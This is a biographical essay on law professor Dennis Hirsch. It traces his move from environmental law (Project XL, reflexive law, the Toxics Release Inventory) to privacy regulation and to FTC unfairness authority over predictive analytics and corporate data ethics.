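# Dennis D. Hirsch: from environmental law to data and AI governance

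## Education, legal practice and environmental law scholarship

Dennis D. Hirsch is an American law professor who works on how companies and governments should govern artificial intelligence (AI). He teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, where he directs the Center on Responsible AI and Governance. He began in environmental law, and from 2006 he applied its methods to privacy.

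Hirsch took a BA at Columbia University and a JD, the American professional law degree, at Yale. He practised with Sidley Austin, a large firm with its roots in Chicago, and with Porter Wright Morris & Arthur, a firm from Columbus, Ohio. The account of his time in practice rests on his own biographies, chiefly Ohio State University's *Dennis Hirsch, B.A., J.D.* and IAPP's *Dennis Hirsch, AIGP*, a profile on the site of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Neither gives dates for the two firms. An undated entry in Justia, a directory of lawyers, lists environmental permitting, the Clean Air Act and Superfund defence among his practice areas. (Superfund is the federal law that makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land.)

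He then taught at Capital University Law School, also in Columbus. His biographies do not give the year he arrived, but he was there by 2005, when, according to IAPP, he began two years as associate dean for faculty and student development. He signed *Green Business and the Importance of Reflexive Law* (2010) as Geraldine W. Howell Professor of Law, a named chair. After moving to Ohio State, he kept the title of professor at Capital for a time, according to *Dennis Hirsch*, an older Ohio State University profile.

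The earliest article on Ohio State's list of Hirsch's publications, from 1996, is an attempt to make sense of the Supreme Court's decisions on welfare rights. In 1998 he published on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, and the dispute at the time over how far it could bend its own rules.

### Command-and-control regulation and its critics

Since about 1970, American pollution law has relied mostly on command-and-control regulation, which sets the same limits or requires the same technology for every firm in a class and penalizes violations. For paper mills, for example, officials identify the best treatment equipment on the market, work out how much a mill using it would discharge, and hold all mills to that limit.

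This partly worked. In *Whither Environmental Reform?*, Mintz (2001) reported a debate among law teachers in which the economist Jan Mazurek credited the Clean Air Act with a 95% fall in lead in the outdoor air, but called it the weakest part of the system because it was rigid. The chip maker Intel changed its products so often that one factory needed a revised air permit every 18 to 22 months, and the delays put many millions of dollars in revenue at risk.

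Others had made the complaint in more general terms. Ginsberg and Cummis (1996), in *EPA's Project XL*, blamed "one size fits all" rules for holding back new technology. Susskind and Secunda, a planning professor at MIT and an EPA enforcement lawyer, listed the criticisms that people were then making of the rules, which were that they wasted money, discouraged invention and gave firms no reason to keep improving. Wiessner (2002), in *Regulatory Innovation*, pointed to the limited reach of regulation, as agencies had a growing number of plants to supervise and also faced pollution from scattered sources, such as run-off from fields and streets.

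Second-generation environmental policy consists of methods that reformers developed to supplement command-and-control rules. These include agreements tailored to a single plant, emissions trading, and management systems that firms use to track and reduce their own pollution. The best-known success is the acid rain programme, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let the stations' owners buy and sell the right to emit.

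Hirsch wrote about the whole family of methods in *Second Generation Environmental Policy and the New Economy*, a 2001 article in Capital's law review. He later cited it for the finding that preventing pollution by changing a product or process costs less than treating the waste at the end of the pipe. Much of his argument depends on this finding. For example, when the Clean Air Act required 3M to cut its solvent emissions by 90%, the company developed a water-based coating and stopped using solvents in that process. Regulators could not sensibly have ordered this change. They hesitate to redesign a production line, and Hirsch thinks they are right to, because they do not know the business well enough and could do real damage. The company's employees do know it, so the problem for the law is how to get them to look for such changes.

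### Project XL

Project XL (short for "eXcellence and Leadership") was the Clinton administration's most visible attempt at an answer. Lund's *Project XL* recounts that in March 1995 President Clinton and Vice President Gore announced 25 measures to reinvent environmental regulation, a few months after Republicans had won control of Congress and begun to press for much deeper cuts in regulation. EPA invited proposals that May for 50 pilot projects and expected each to take about six months from proposal to signature.

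Under the bargain, a company named the federal requirements from which it wanted relief and described what it would do instead. In return, it had to promise "superior environmental performance", meaning better results than full compliance with existing rules would have produced. It also had to win the support of stakeholders (neighbours, local government and environmental groups). EPA judged the proposal against eight criteria, and later asked applicants to show a link between the relief they wanted and the gain they promised. If the agency approved, the parties negotiated a final project agreement, a new permit or rule put the terms into effect, and monitoring began.

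Andersen Corporation, which makes windows and patio doors in Bayport, Minnesota, went through all of this. Wiessner followed the case as a lawyer for an environmental group that sat on the stakeholder panel. Andersen ended up asking for relief from only two federal rules, and Wiessner thought the modest request helped. Even so, the permit took more than four years. At least five EPA offices had a say, each with its own priorities, and the company was slow to be candid with regulators who might use the information against it. Such delays were expensive. *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, surveyed 11 XL projects and put the average fixed cost of an agreement at over $450,000 per firm.

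3M made a bolder proposal for its adhesives plant in Hutchinson, Minnesota, seeking flexibility across many requirements. The draft permit would have required the plant to keep toxic air emissions at or below the state health department's risk values, report emissions and compliance online, and run an environmental management system with outside audits. But 3M wanted credit for pollution it had already cut voluntarily, and EPA would not accept past reductions in place of future performance. 3M, in turn, would not accept an enforceable guarantee of superior performance as EPA defined it. It feared that the plant would in effect be subject to two sets of rules, and that EPA could find it in breach even when its emissions were far below the legal limits. The company withdrew. According to Wiessner, some local environmentalists were glad because they suspected 3M of gaming the system.

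One of 3M's demands was that EPA approve the permit through a rule written for that site alone. The company had good reason to ask, because Congress had passed no statute for Project XL. Existing statutes still bound every plant and gave EPA no general power to waive them in exchange for something better. The agency could promise not to enforce a requirement, but the requirement remained law, and the main pollution statutes let private citizens sue over a breach. A site-specific rule gave a company more protection, but only as far as the statute allowed. EPA could also ask Congress to change the law. The *Environmental Law Reporter*'s *Project XL utility accumulation* covers a case in which environmental groups challenged an XL rule under the federal waste statute. EPA staff joked that "if it ain't illegal it ain't XL". John Walke, who had worked on the programme as an EPA lawyer before joining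 an environmental group, told the law teachers' debate that the joke was true.

Hirsch addressed this question in his 1998 *University of Illinois Law Review* article, *Bill and Al's XL-ent Adventure*, which its subtitle describes as an analysis of EPA's legal authority to carry out the programme. Mintz observed that without a sound legal basis EPA could not assure a company that its agreement would survive a lawsuit, and a company without that assurance has little reason to spend half a million dollars on negotiating.

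Critics also objected to the deals themselves, apart from their legality. The law professor Bradford Mank warned that moving from uniform rules to private bargains could weaken public control, treat similar firms differently and allow "sweetheart deals". Rena Steinzor, also a law professor, saw a free-for-all in which companies asked for long lists of unrelated exemptions. Walke added that EPA approved weak projects in the administration's last 18 months to reach Gore's target of 50.

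Hirsch defended the programme in *Project XL and the Special Case: The EPA's Untold Success Story*, published in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* in 2001. Ohio State University's list credits the article to Jerry L. Anderson and Hirsch, in that order. The title suggests that they answered the charge of favouritism by arguing that a rule written for a whole industry will fit some plants badly, so an agreement that corrects the misfit at one of them need not be a favour to its owner. On that reading, the defence makes XL a way to handle unusual cases, which is much less than the model for a new kind of regulation that its promoters had advertised. Andersen's experience fits this more modest claim better.

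It is hard to establish whether XL succeeded. EPA's *Directory of Project Experiments and Results* covers 53 projects and proposals, of which 16 had been running for a year or more, and the sponsors EPA lists include the Postal Service in Denver and the United Egg Producers. These figures don't measure success, and the descriptions of the projects' benefits come from the agency that ran them. Mazurek said that EPA had discouraged Resources for the Future from evaluating the programme independently. David Spence, who teaches at a business school, thought the gains were real and blamed opponents inside EPA for setting requirements that few applicants could meet. Mintz sided with the critics and predicted that few people would regret the programme's end.

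Hirsch and Anderson also wrote a textbook, *Environmental Law Practice*, which uses problems and exercises to train law students. The first edition came out in 1999, and the fourth, which had two more authors, in 2018.

### Reflexive law and green business

By 2010 Hirsch had already applied environmental ideas to privacy law, but he was still writing about the environment. In an article that year, he asked what kind of law would produce more "green business", by which he meant voluntary steps that improve both a firm's environmental record and its competitive position.

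The accepted answer came from Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, who held that markets alone would miss many such opportunities. He argued that rules encourage invention when they set a result and leave the method to the firm, but deter it when they prescribe a technology. Hirsch accepted much of this but raised a difficulty about cost, drawing on work by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer. To set a required result, a regulator must know in advance roughly how much improvement is possible and be able to measure it afterwards. At 3M, the company asked employees to look for ways to prevent pollution, and their nearly 5,000 projects eliminated 2.2 billion pounds of pollutants and saved about $1 billion. The projects were small and involved different substances at different points in the operation, so no official could have predicted them or set a target for each. The same is true of IKEA's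 practice of tracing its wood and rating the suppliers.

This resembles Project XL, which also required a result, "superior environmental performance," that was set plant by plant. The effort to define it at Hutchinson took thousands of hours and failed.

Hirsch's remedy was reflexive law, which pushes organisations to examine and correct their own conduct without dictating the result. The German social theorist Gunther Teubner introduced the term in 1983, and Eric Orts developed it for environmental law in 1995. In this theory, society is a set of subsystems, including business, which the law steers badly from outside but can prompt to reflect on the harm they do. In Hirsch's version, the law aims to get firms to adopt a social goal as their own and then manage themselves creatively to reach it. He groups the tools into those based on information, communication with stakeholders, and procedures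 such as compulsory planning.

His main illustration is the Toxics Release Inventory. Federal law requires facilities that use toxic substances to report each year how much they have released or sent elsewhere. EPA publishes the figures, and journalists and environmental groups use them to rank polluters by industry, state and zip code. The law does not require facilities to release less, but companies do not want to be near the top of such a list. Hirsch cites studies that credit the inventory with a 45% drop in toxic releases between 1988 and 1998. That figure calls for some caution, because the facilities supply the numbers themselves and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, but it is still a large drop for a reporting requirement.

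In *A Holistic Policy Agenda to Promote Green Business* (2012), Hirsch again recommended using reflexive law alongside markets, technology rules and outcome rules, not in place of them.

Hirsch acknowledged the objection that a firm left to correct itself might only improve its image, and he gave BP as an example. From 2000, the oil company spent over $200 million presenting itself as "Beyond Petroleum", and analysts thought the campaign had added $3 billion to the value of its brand. The Deepwater Horizon spill followed in 2010. Hirsch did not claim to know whether the branding had hidden a dangerous culture all along or an improving culture had deteriorated. He conceded that his success stories were anecdotes and that the field needed more empirical study. He went ahead with the theory because governments were already acting on Porter's incomplete account, and because the economics of preventing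 pollution gave some reason to expect that self-directed efforts would be cheaper.

The evidence he had was mixed. A review by the law professor Kurt Strasser had tentatively concluded that firms that adopt an environmental management system tend to do less environmental damage, while firms that only pledge to reach a stated goal do not. This supports Hirsch's emphasis on internal procedure over promises. But those firms had adopted their systems voluntarily, and a company that adopts one because the law requires it may not take it as seriously.

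## Applying environmental law to privacy, 2005 to 2016

Hirsch first applied his environmental law methods to privacy while he was associate dean at Capital. In *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006), he compared data businesses with smokestack industries and asked which pollution control tools could protect privacy. He made much the same case in a book chapter, *Is Privacy Regulation the Environmental Law of the Information Age?* (2006).

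### Smokestacks and databases

Hirsch argued that information businesses harm privacy in the same way that factories pollute. A factory does not pay for the lung disease its smoke causes downwind, so it emits more smoke than it would if it had to pay. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it a negative externality. As Hirsch explained in *The Law and Policy of Online Privacy* (2011), information businesses harm privacy because personal information is valuable to them, for marketing among other things, and not because they have anything against privacy.

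He drew a second concept from environmental thought, the tragedy of the commons. When many people share a resource, each gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only a small part of the damage, so together they ruin it. Overfishing is the usual example. Spam fits the pattern because each advertiser gains from sending one more message, but everyone who uses email suffers if people stop reading their email.

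If privacy harms have the same structure as environmental harms, experience with environmental law may help in regulating privacy. Hirsch recommended second-generation methods for privacy rather than command-and-control rules. Command-and-control rules work well enough for slow-moving industries that pose serious risks, such as factories that discharge toxic chemicals. But data businesses change their technology and business models so fast that officials cannot learn enough about them, and a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. This argument depends little on the comparison between privacy harms and pollution. Intel's air permits had prompted the same complaint, and it would apply to any fast-changing industry, whether or not it polluted.

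He proposed adapting three tools: environmental covenants (agreements that a government negotiates with industry), management systems, and an emission fee to combat spam.

The fee is the easiest to work through. Ayres and Funk (2003), in *Marketing Privacy*, had already described telemarketing calls, spam and junk mail as a negative externality, because the sender does not compensate people for the nuisance. Suppose that a firm expects to earn $500 by emailing a million people, and that each email takes its recipient two seconds, or about 555 hours in total. If an hour of people's time is worth $10, the firm wastes more than $5,500 worth of their time to earn $500. A fee of half a cent per message would come to $5,000, so the mailing would lose money. The firm could still write to the 2,000 people most likely to buy, since that would cost it only $10, and no official would have to decide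 which messages to allow.

Ayres and Funk preferred to let each consumer set a per-minute price for listening to telemarketers and keep the money. Either scheme depends on finding the sender, and spam is harder to trace to its source than pollution from a chimney.

### The Dutch codes of conduct

The Dutch government had often negotiated covenants with whole industries, for example on how firms would cut greenhouse gases, and had taken a similar approach to privacy since 1989. Hirsch went to study the results in spring 2010 as a Fulbright professor at the University of Amsterdam. He also taught privacy law there and, according to IAPP, returns each summer to teach in the university's Summer Course on Privacy Law and Policy.

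In the United States, the privacy debate had stalled between people who wanted government rules and people who wanted industry to write its own. Rubinstein reports in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* that critics thought the industry's voluntary codes implemented privacy principles weakly and gave companies too little reason to join. In his 2011 article, Hirsch suggested co-regulation, in which government and industry share the work of writing and enforcing rules, as a way past the deadlock. He analysed the statutes European countries had used to try it.

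Hirsch published the Dutch findings in *Going Dutch?* (2013), for which he conducted 26 interviews and studied five of the country's twenty codes in depth. The regulator, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, let him interview only one serving official, but he found five former officials to interview. He spoke to only two privacy advocates and one journalist who followed the subject, so his account relies heavily on people who had negotiated the codes.

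Dutch law stated its requirements broadly. For example, a company could use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one for which it had collected them, but the law did not specify whether a group that owned a bank could use the bank's customer records to sell insurance. The data protection authority could not issue binding rules on such questions. Instead, trade associations drafted codes of conduct that interpreted the law for their sectors and asked the authority to approve them.

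Formally, the authority had thirteen weeks to reach a preliminary decision, outsiders then had six weeks to comment, and the authority had to decide within six months of the application. Thirteen weeks was far too short in practice, so the authority and the association negotiated before the association applied. Some codes took two or three meetings, others took ten or twenty over several years, and the banks needed five years. By the time the public could comment, the authority had usually agreed to the text and had little wish to change it. The 1989 law had required drafters to consult groups representing the people whose data was on file, but there were too few such groups, and parliament dropped the requirement in 2000.

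An approved code lasted five years. The authority treated a firm that followed the code as complying with the law (a "safe harbour"). If a firm signed up and then broke the code, the authority considered it to have broken the law. Courts could still interpret the law differently.

The negotiations sometimes produced good solutions. For instance, the banks wanted to analyse customer records to find out who might buy their products, but the authority doubted that this was a compatible purpose. It turned out that the authority mainly objected to profiles of individuals, while the banks only needed to know what type of customer bought what. The code therefore allowed statistical analysis of customers as a group.

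The private investigators' code was much worse. The law required investigators to tell people when they had collected information about them. When an investigation found an employee innocent, the employer who had ordered it did not want the employee to know. The authority agreed that the employer could give the notice instead and show the investigator proof, but nobody had to check the proof. A former official told Hirsch that the authority had always known this was a weak point. A 2007 study found that firms were widely breaking the notice requirement, mostly when the employee was innocent.

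The authority did not always give in. It insisted that trade information bureaus, which resemble American credit agencies, get people's consent before questioning their landlords or employers. The bureaus refused, and their code expired. An investigation of the industry also found that lawyers and bailiffs were unlawfully trading personal information with the bureaus, which had not come out in the negotiations. Hirsch concluded that industry had undue influence in some cases but had not captured the agency.

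Another finding was that the Dutch codes hardly changed during their five-year terms, because neither side wanted to reopen a bargain that had taken so much work. This is awkward for his 2006 argument, which recommended flexible tools largely because data businesses change so fast. The Dutch government had also expected codes to keep up better than regulations would.

Hirsch nevertheless thought the United States could use the model, with independent audits, a role for outside groups and protection for new companies. Three bills in Congress and a 2012 White House paper had already proposed something like it, though none of the bills became law. It was uncertain whether the method would work outside the Netherlands, since several of the people he interviewed credited it to a Dutch habit of consensus, which they traced to the shared work of keeping the sea off reclaimed land.

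### One code for many countries

A company that moves personal data across borders may have to follow the privacy law of every country involved. *In Search of the Holy Grail* (2013) proposes addressing this problem with sector codes, because Hirsch thought a detailed treaty was out of reach.

Three schemes already used codes for this purpose. Under the European Union's Binding Corporate Rules, a multinational wrote rules for its own operations and had a regulator approve them. An Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) scheme also approved codes company by company. Under the Safe Harbor agreement between the United States and the EU, firms certified their own compliance. Hirsch objected that only large companies could afford to write and negotiate their own code. Just 39 had completed the European process, among them General Electric, Citigroup and Shell. If thousands more had joined, regulators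 and privacy groups could not have kept up. Bargaining one plant at a time had burdened Project XL in much the same way.

Safe Harbor also let companies join a general programme open to any industry. But a code for every industry cannot draw on what a particular industry knows about itself, which was the main reason for letting industry draft the rules. A sector code avoids both problems because small firms can share the cost through a trade association that knows the industry.

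Hirsch proposed that an association write one code and submit it to both the European authorities and a reviewer approved by APEC. To see whether one text could satisfy both, he compared four sets of rules: the EU's 1995 directive, the regulation that would replace it, APEC's principles, and one of the bills in Congress. All four covered nine requirements, including consent, security and people's access to their own data, and three of the four covered another five. He cautioned that this was only a first look. Two laws can both require consent, for example, but only one may let a company assume it until the customer objects. A universal code would have to adopt the strictest version of every rule, and he hoped that firms would accept this in exchange for a single rulebook.

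He also took seriously the risk that industry would write weak rules for itself. Negotiated regulation can lead to "sweetheart deals", a charge Mank had made against Project XL. The safeguards were a regulator willing to refuse approval and the participation of outside groups in the negotiations. The private investigators' code shows that regulators do not always refuse. As for outside groups, more than 200 representatives attended the start of an American attempt to negotiate a code for mobile apps, and Hirsch wondered whether so large a group could agree on anything meaningful.

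Cost was probably the bigger obstacle. European law had allowed EU-wide sector codes since 1995, but by 2013 only the direct marketing industry had obtained one. If other sectors found approval from one system too expensive, few were likely to seek it from two. APEC would also have had to open its process to trade associations and give its approval more legal weight, because a company with an approved code still had to obey each member country's law.

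### Oil spills, trust and management systems

Technology enthusiasts often call data "the new oil". In *Glass House Effect* (2013), Hirsch replied that they overlooked the equivalent of oil spills: data breaches, which criminals and human error regularly cause. He compared a victim of identity theft, stuck with unwanted credit cards and bills, to a bird in an oil slick. The full article appeared in the *Maine Law Review* in 2014, under a title that plays on the greenhouse effect.

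He proposed borrowing from the law on oil spills. The main American statute, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, makes the responsible company pay for the clean-up and for other people's losses, within limits, even if it was not careless. It also phased out single-hull tankers. An equivalent for data might make a retailer that leaks card numbers pay the banks for new cards and compensate customers for their trouble. It might also require encryption, much as the Act requires a second hull.

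Hirsch presented the paper at a symposium in Maine soon after large breaches at Target and Neiman Marcus. IAPP's *Proposal* (2014) quotes him as offering "provocative suggestions" rather than finished proposals. His suggestions suit breaches fairly well because a breach, like a spill, is an accident the company also wants to avoid. They are less useful against a company that collects and sells personal data on purpose. Even with a breach, a fraud victim may have trouble proving which company lost the card number, whereas investigators can often match an oil slick to a ship.

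In two 2016 papers, Hirsch returned to his ideas from 2006. *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons* treated users' trust as a shared resource, like a fishery. A company that abuses trust keeps all the profit, but other companies share the harm when people become wary of sharing information. *Big Data Sustainability*, written with Jonathan King, proposed that companies manage the risks of data analysis as they manage pollution, using a system to find problems while a project is being developed instead of cleaning up afterwards.

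### How far the comparison holds

The comparison between privacy harms and pollution is weakest in its starting premise, that privacy harms are externalities. People downwind of a factory have no dealings with it, but a shopper who gives a store an email address in return for a discount has made a bargain. There is no externality if the shopper understands the bargain and it harms nobody else. If the shopper doesn't understand it, the problem looks more like misleading advertising than pollution.

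One way around this is to look for a different kind of harm. In *Data Pollution*, Ben Shahar (2018) argued that lawyers had focused too much on the privacy of the people who give up their data and had largely ignored the damage to other people and to public goods. This makes the comparison with pollution stronger, but it moves away from the injuries to personal privacy that Hirsch's 2006 article was about.

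Schafer (2016), in *Compelling truth*, treats privacy as a common good and quotes Regan's argument that when some people waive their privacy, everyone's privacy is worth less. For example, if most drivers let their insurer track them, a driver who refuses could look like a bad risk.

Data also differ from fish because any number of companies can use the same record without using it up. Personal data therefore cannot be the commons that companies exhaust. Attention can run out, as the spam example shows, and so can trust, which makes the 2016 paper's version of the argument sounder than a general claim about data. Schafer sees an advantage in data not being used up, since people who manage their data jointly have less to argue about. He favours joint control, on the model of a union or credit cooperative, because one Facebook user's data are worth too little to bargain with.

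Lost privacy is also hard to measure. A regulator can weigh sulphur dioxide, but lost privacy has no agreed unit, so it is hard to set a fee except for things that can be counted, such as spam. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, acknowledged that people know little about the costs and benefits of collecting personal information. These cannot be inferred from consumers' behaviour either, since research he cites found no systematic link between how much people worry about privacy and what they choose.

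Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, therefore borrowed a different tool from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study and publish the likely effects of major projects before going ahead. He proposed a similar "privacy impact notice" for any government or company planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces, and considered extending it to online spaces such as Facebook. Opponents could sue over an incomplete notice and delay the project, which would give planners a reason to collect less data, but legitimate projects would have safe harbours.

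The notices would work through publicity, like the reporting laws that Hirsch had praised as reflexive law, and would not forbid any surveillance. They would also gather the facts that stricter regulation would need later. This approach suited a country that had no general privacy statute for a Dutch-style code to interpret.

Froomkin expected critics to object that the First Amendment protects the collection of data, that environmental impact statements are a poor tool, and that notices are useless. He thought a duty to disclose was less likely to raise constitutional problems than limits on keeping or using data. He granted that impact statements had gone out of fashion, but argued that officials and builders had learned a great deal from them in the early days of environmental law, and that American privacy law was still in its early days. Froomkin also wanted the notices to cover the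 National Security Agency's surveillance of phone calls and email. This would be the hardest case, because an agency that works in secret has strong reasons to keep its notices vague.

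## Ohio State, predictive analytics and the study of corporate data ethics, 2015 to 2024

Hirsch probably moved from Capital to Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law between 2015 and September 2017. His biographies do not give the year, but a 2015 article lists only his Capital post, and by September 2017 he was studying companies with a team of Ohio State colleagues. His Capital title still appears beside his Ohio State title in *Data Ethics* (2019), which he wrote for a risk management magazine, and in a RIMS profile of May 2021. It is unclear when he gave it up. The date of his joint appointment in computer science is also uncertain. The 2021 profile does not mention it, but he was using the title by August 2023. The university also gave him a named chair, according to the Translational Data Analytics Institute's *Dennis Hirsch Invested as Lawrence “Larry” Herman Professor in Law*.

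At Ohio State, Hirsch directed the Program on Data and Governance, which the law college ran with the university's data institute. Its founding date is unconfirmed, but the Program on Data and Governance (2021) lists a March 2019 publication analysing Ohio's cybersecurity law, the Data Protection Act. In April 2020 the institute chose him to lead researchers from many fields. According to the programme's *2020 Highlights*, they were to study the "negative externalities" of data science, a term he had earlier taken from the economics of pollution.

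### Why consent fails

American privacy law relies mainly on notice and consent, under which a company tells people what data it collects and why, and they can refuse. Hirsch came to think that this could not protect people from predictive analytics, which uses statistical or machine-learning models to infer facts about people or predict their behaviour from data.

Hirsch often used the retailer Target as an example. As he told it in *That's Unfair! Or is it?* (2015), Target compared its sales records with public birth listings and baby shower registries. It found about two dozen products that women commonly bought in the months before giving birth, such as unscented lotion and calcium supplements. It then looked for this pattern among current customers and sent baby coupons to those with high "pregnancy prediction" scores. A man complained that his fifteen-year-old daughter was getting the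 coupons, and apologised when he learned that she was pregnant.

Buying lotion reveals nothing sensitive by itself, and the girl could not have known what her purchases revealed together. Even if she had agreed to let Target record them, she would not have meaningfully agreed to let it discover her pregnancy. Often the company can't describe the purpose in advance either, because it collects the data first and looks for patterns later. Consent also does little about harms other than lost privacy, such as a lender refusing someone a loan because of a correlation it found in other people's records.

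This is a stronger case for regulation than the pollution analogy provided. When a store uses predictive analytics, a shopper can't judge whether a discount is worth the data she trades for it, even if the store is truthful about everything it collects.

### The unfairness test

Hirsch wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to address the problem. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and in this area the agency had mostly pursued companies for deception, such as promising to protect customers' data and then failing to.

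A 2008 case shows the limits of that approach. CompuCredit issued credit cards to people who would not normally qualify for them. As Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024) recount in *Business Data Ethics*, the company found that customers who defaulted had used their cards more often at pawn shops, massage parlours and marriage counsellors. It then halved the credit limits of current customers who used their cards in the same way. The FTC sued CompuCredit for misrepresenting its scoring model, not for using it, so a company that described its model honestly could have kept cutting credit limits on this basis.

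The FTC's unfairness authority goes further. The statute lets the agency declare a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In the 2015 article, Hirsch applied this test to a lender that predicts who is likely to have a heart attack and refuses them loans. He assumed the model did not single out a racial or other protected group, because that might already be illegal. Disability law would not help the applicants, since someone only at risk of a heart attack does not count as disabled.

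The lender's practice meets the first condition because being unable to borrow is a real, nontrivial injury. (Target's coupons would be a harder case because lawyers disagree about whether purely emotional harm counts.) It meets the second because few applicants could find out what the lender had inferred about them, let alone avoid it by choosing another lender.

The third condition is the difficult one. The lender hurts people who may never have a heart attack, including some who are taking steps to prevent one. But if its predictions are accurate, it loses less money on bad loans, and other borrowers may pay lower interest. Hirsch did not say whether the harm or the benefit should count for more. He noted that the FTC may consider "established public policies" as evidence, though not as the primary basis for its decision. He listed possible sources of these policies, including constitutional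 law, credit reporting law and civil rights statutes.

The closest item on his list is probably the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which limits how employers and health insurers can use genetic information. One could argue that Congress thought it wrong to penalize people for an illness they might never get, or that Congress considered the problem and chose not to restrict lenders. Hirsch acknowledged that turning his list into a usable framework would take further research.

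Congress had good reason to tie the FTC to existing policy. In the 1970s the agency used its unfairness authority aggressively, and critics said it was enforcing the commissioners' personal views. At one point Congress refused to fund the agency, which had to close for several days. The FTC narrowed its policy in 1980, and in 1994 Congress wrote the three-part test into the statute.

Hirsch also had to show that the FTC's authority covered data analysis, much as he had once examined whether EPA had the power to run Project XL. He relied on an FTC case against the hotel company Wyndham, where hackers had accessed customer records three times. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over data security, citing the Supreme Court's decision that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. A federal district court rejected the argument in 2014 and held that the FTC could develop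 its standards case by case without writing rules first. An appeals court upheld the decision in August 2015.

Hirsch thought the same reasoning would apply to predictive analytics. He liked the case-by-case method because the FTC could learn about a new field as it went along, though he conceded that companies would be less certain about what was allowed.

In his longer treatment, *From Individual Control to Social Protection* (2020), published in the *Maryland Law Review*, Hirsch argued that privacy law should rely less on individuals controlling their data and more on public authorities setting standards for what companies may do with it. He examined several proposals for making this change, including Jack Balkin's that companies owe their users duties of loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do, and Danielle Citron's that people have procedural rights when a computer makes decisions about them.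 He concluded that the unfairness authority offered a comprehensive solution that needed no new legislation.

But the FTC's unfairness authority rests on one broad word, so its use depends on willing commissioners and on judges who will allow it. Selbst and Barocas (2022), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, also favoured using it against discriminatory AI, because the FTC can reach more kinds of business and harm than discrimination law can. They had to answer the objection that unfairness does not include discrimination. Another obstacle was the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The tobacco decision that Wyndham cited is an important source of that doctrine, so the district court's ruling may not have settled the matter for AI.

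### The Algorithmic Fairness Act

On 17 December 2020 Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced the Algorithmic Fairness Act to give the FTC clearer instructions. According to his office's *Sen. Coons introduces legislation to ensure consumers are treated fairly by algorithms* (2020), the bill would have directed the FTC to use its unfairness standard against algorithmic decisions about who gets opportunities such as jobs, housing, education and health care. Companies would have had to keep a record of the data and method behind each decision and of how they had trained the algorithm. They would also have had to tell people that an algorithm had assessed them, show them the information it had used and let them correct it.

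Hirsch argued in his article that the FTC could act under existing law, whereas the bill would have required it to act. The bill was also narrower, because it dealt with decisions about eligibility, while Hirsch also worried about companies using predictions to manipulate people.

The bill brought back notice, but moved it to after the decision, when it is more useful. A rejected borrower who sees the lender's file at least knows the decision and can look for mistakes, while a shopper reading a privacy policy cannot know what the data will reveal. Seeing the file would not help the borrower whose heart disease was accurately predicted, and the FTC would still need to decide that using the prediction was unfair.

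The bill lapsed when the 116th Congress ended on 3 January 2021, less than three weeks after Coons introduced it.

Hirsch's Ohio State University biography calls his 2020 article "one of the inspirations" for the bill, but Coons's press release does not mention him. The claim is plausible, though it rests on Hirsch's own biography. Coons had given the keynote for the programme's webinar series that October, according to the Translational Data Analytics Institute's *Business Data Ethics Webinar Series*, and the bill used the same legal standard that Hirsch had recommended.

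### How companies practised data ethics

The webinars presented a study that Hirsch had started in 2017 to find out what companies meant by "data ethics" and why they pursued it when the law did not require it. He recruited Ohio State colleagues from business, computer science, philosophy and sociology.

The team interviewed 23 people between September 2017 and March 2019, for 75 minutes on average. They began with people they knew and asked each one to suggest others. Some of the 23 managed privacy or ethics at companies, and others were lawyers, consultants or think tank staff who advised companies. The survey ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Five trade associations and think tanks sent it to 246 companies, of which 51 responded and 24 answered every question. Most of the published results come from a core group of 31.

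The people Hirsch and his colleagues interviewed mostly understood data ethics as going beyond legal requirements to reduce the harm from data analysis, and seldom as following a particular moral philosophy. The researchers compared this to the way some companies cut pollution below the legal limit to keep the public's goodwill.

About 80% of respondents said their companies gave a great deal of attention to privacy, and nearly half said the same of discrimination. Manipulation got much less attention, despite the recent scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to infer people's personalities and target them with political advertisements. Most respondents considered job losses from automation essentially irrelevant.

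The companies went beyond the law mainly for strategic reasons. They wanted to keep the trust of customers, regulators and business partners. One lawyer warned clients that a legal project could still lead to a bad story in the *New York Times*. Technology companies also feared losing young engineers, who were hard to replace and could leave if they disliked what the company did. A few people said that their company or its chief executive simply held strong values.

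Another reason, according to one consultant, was that an ethics process let some companies use more of their data. Companies that had no way of deciding whether a project was acceptable tended to drop it, the consultant said, and some ended up using only 30% or 40% of their data.

The survey gave some support to the idea that companies were responding to pressure. More than 75% of companies in industries that had faced critical media coverage had a policy on the risks of data analysis, compared with 40% in other industries. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the authors did not claim that the coverage had led companies to adopt policies.

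### Drawing ethical lines

Companies found it much harder to decide which projects were unethical. Many looked first to published sets of principles, of which there were dozens. In the CompuCredit case, a principle such as "do good" could support lower credit limits, because they keep people from taking on too much debt, or count against them, because people might avoid marriage counselling to protect their credit. One manager tried to turn human rights principles into questions for software developers and gave up after 34 pages.

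Others relied on informal tests. A manager at a retailer asked whether a project put the customer first, whether the company ought to do it and whether it suited the brand. The manager also told marketing staff that they could persuade customers but should stop if they felt they were manipulating them. This approach relies on the judgement of people whose job is to sell things, and the authors noted that it left a great deal open to interpretation.

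Such tests could not settle some questions about bias. If women show less interest than men in advertisements for certain highly paid jobs, an algorithm trained on their past behaviour would probably show the advertisements to more men. Data scientists were asking the company's lawyers and privacy staff whether it should still show them to men and women equally, and the staff had no agreed answer.

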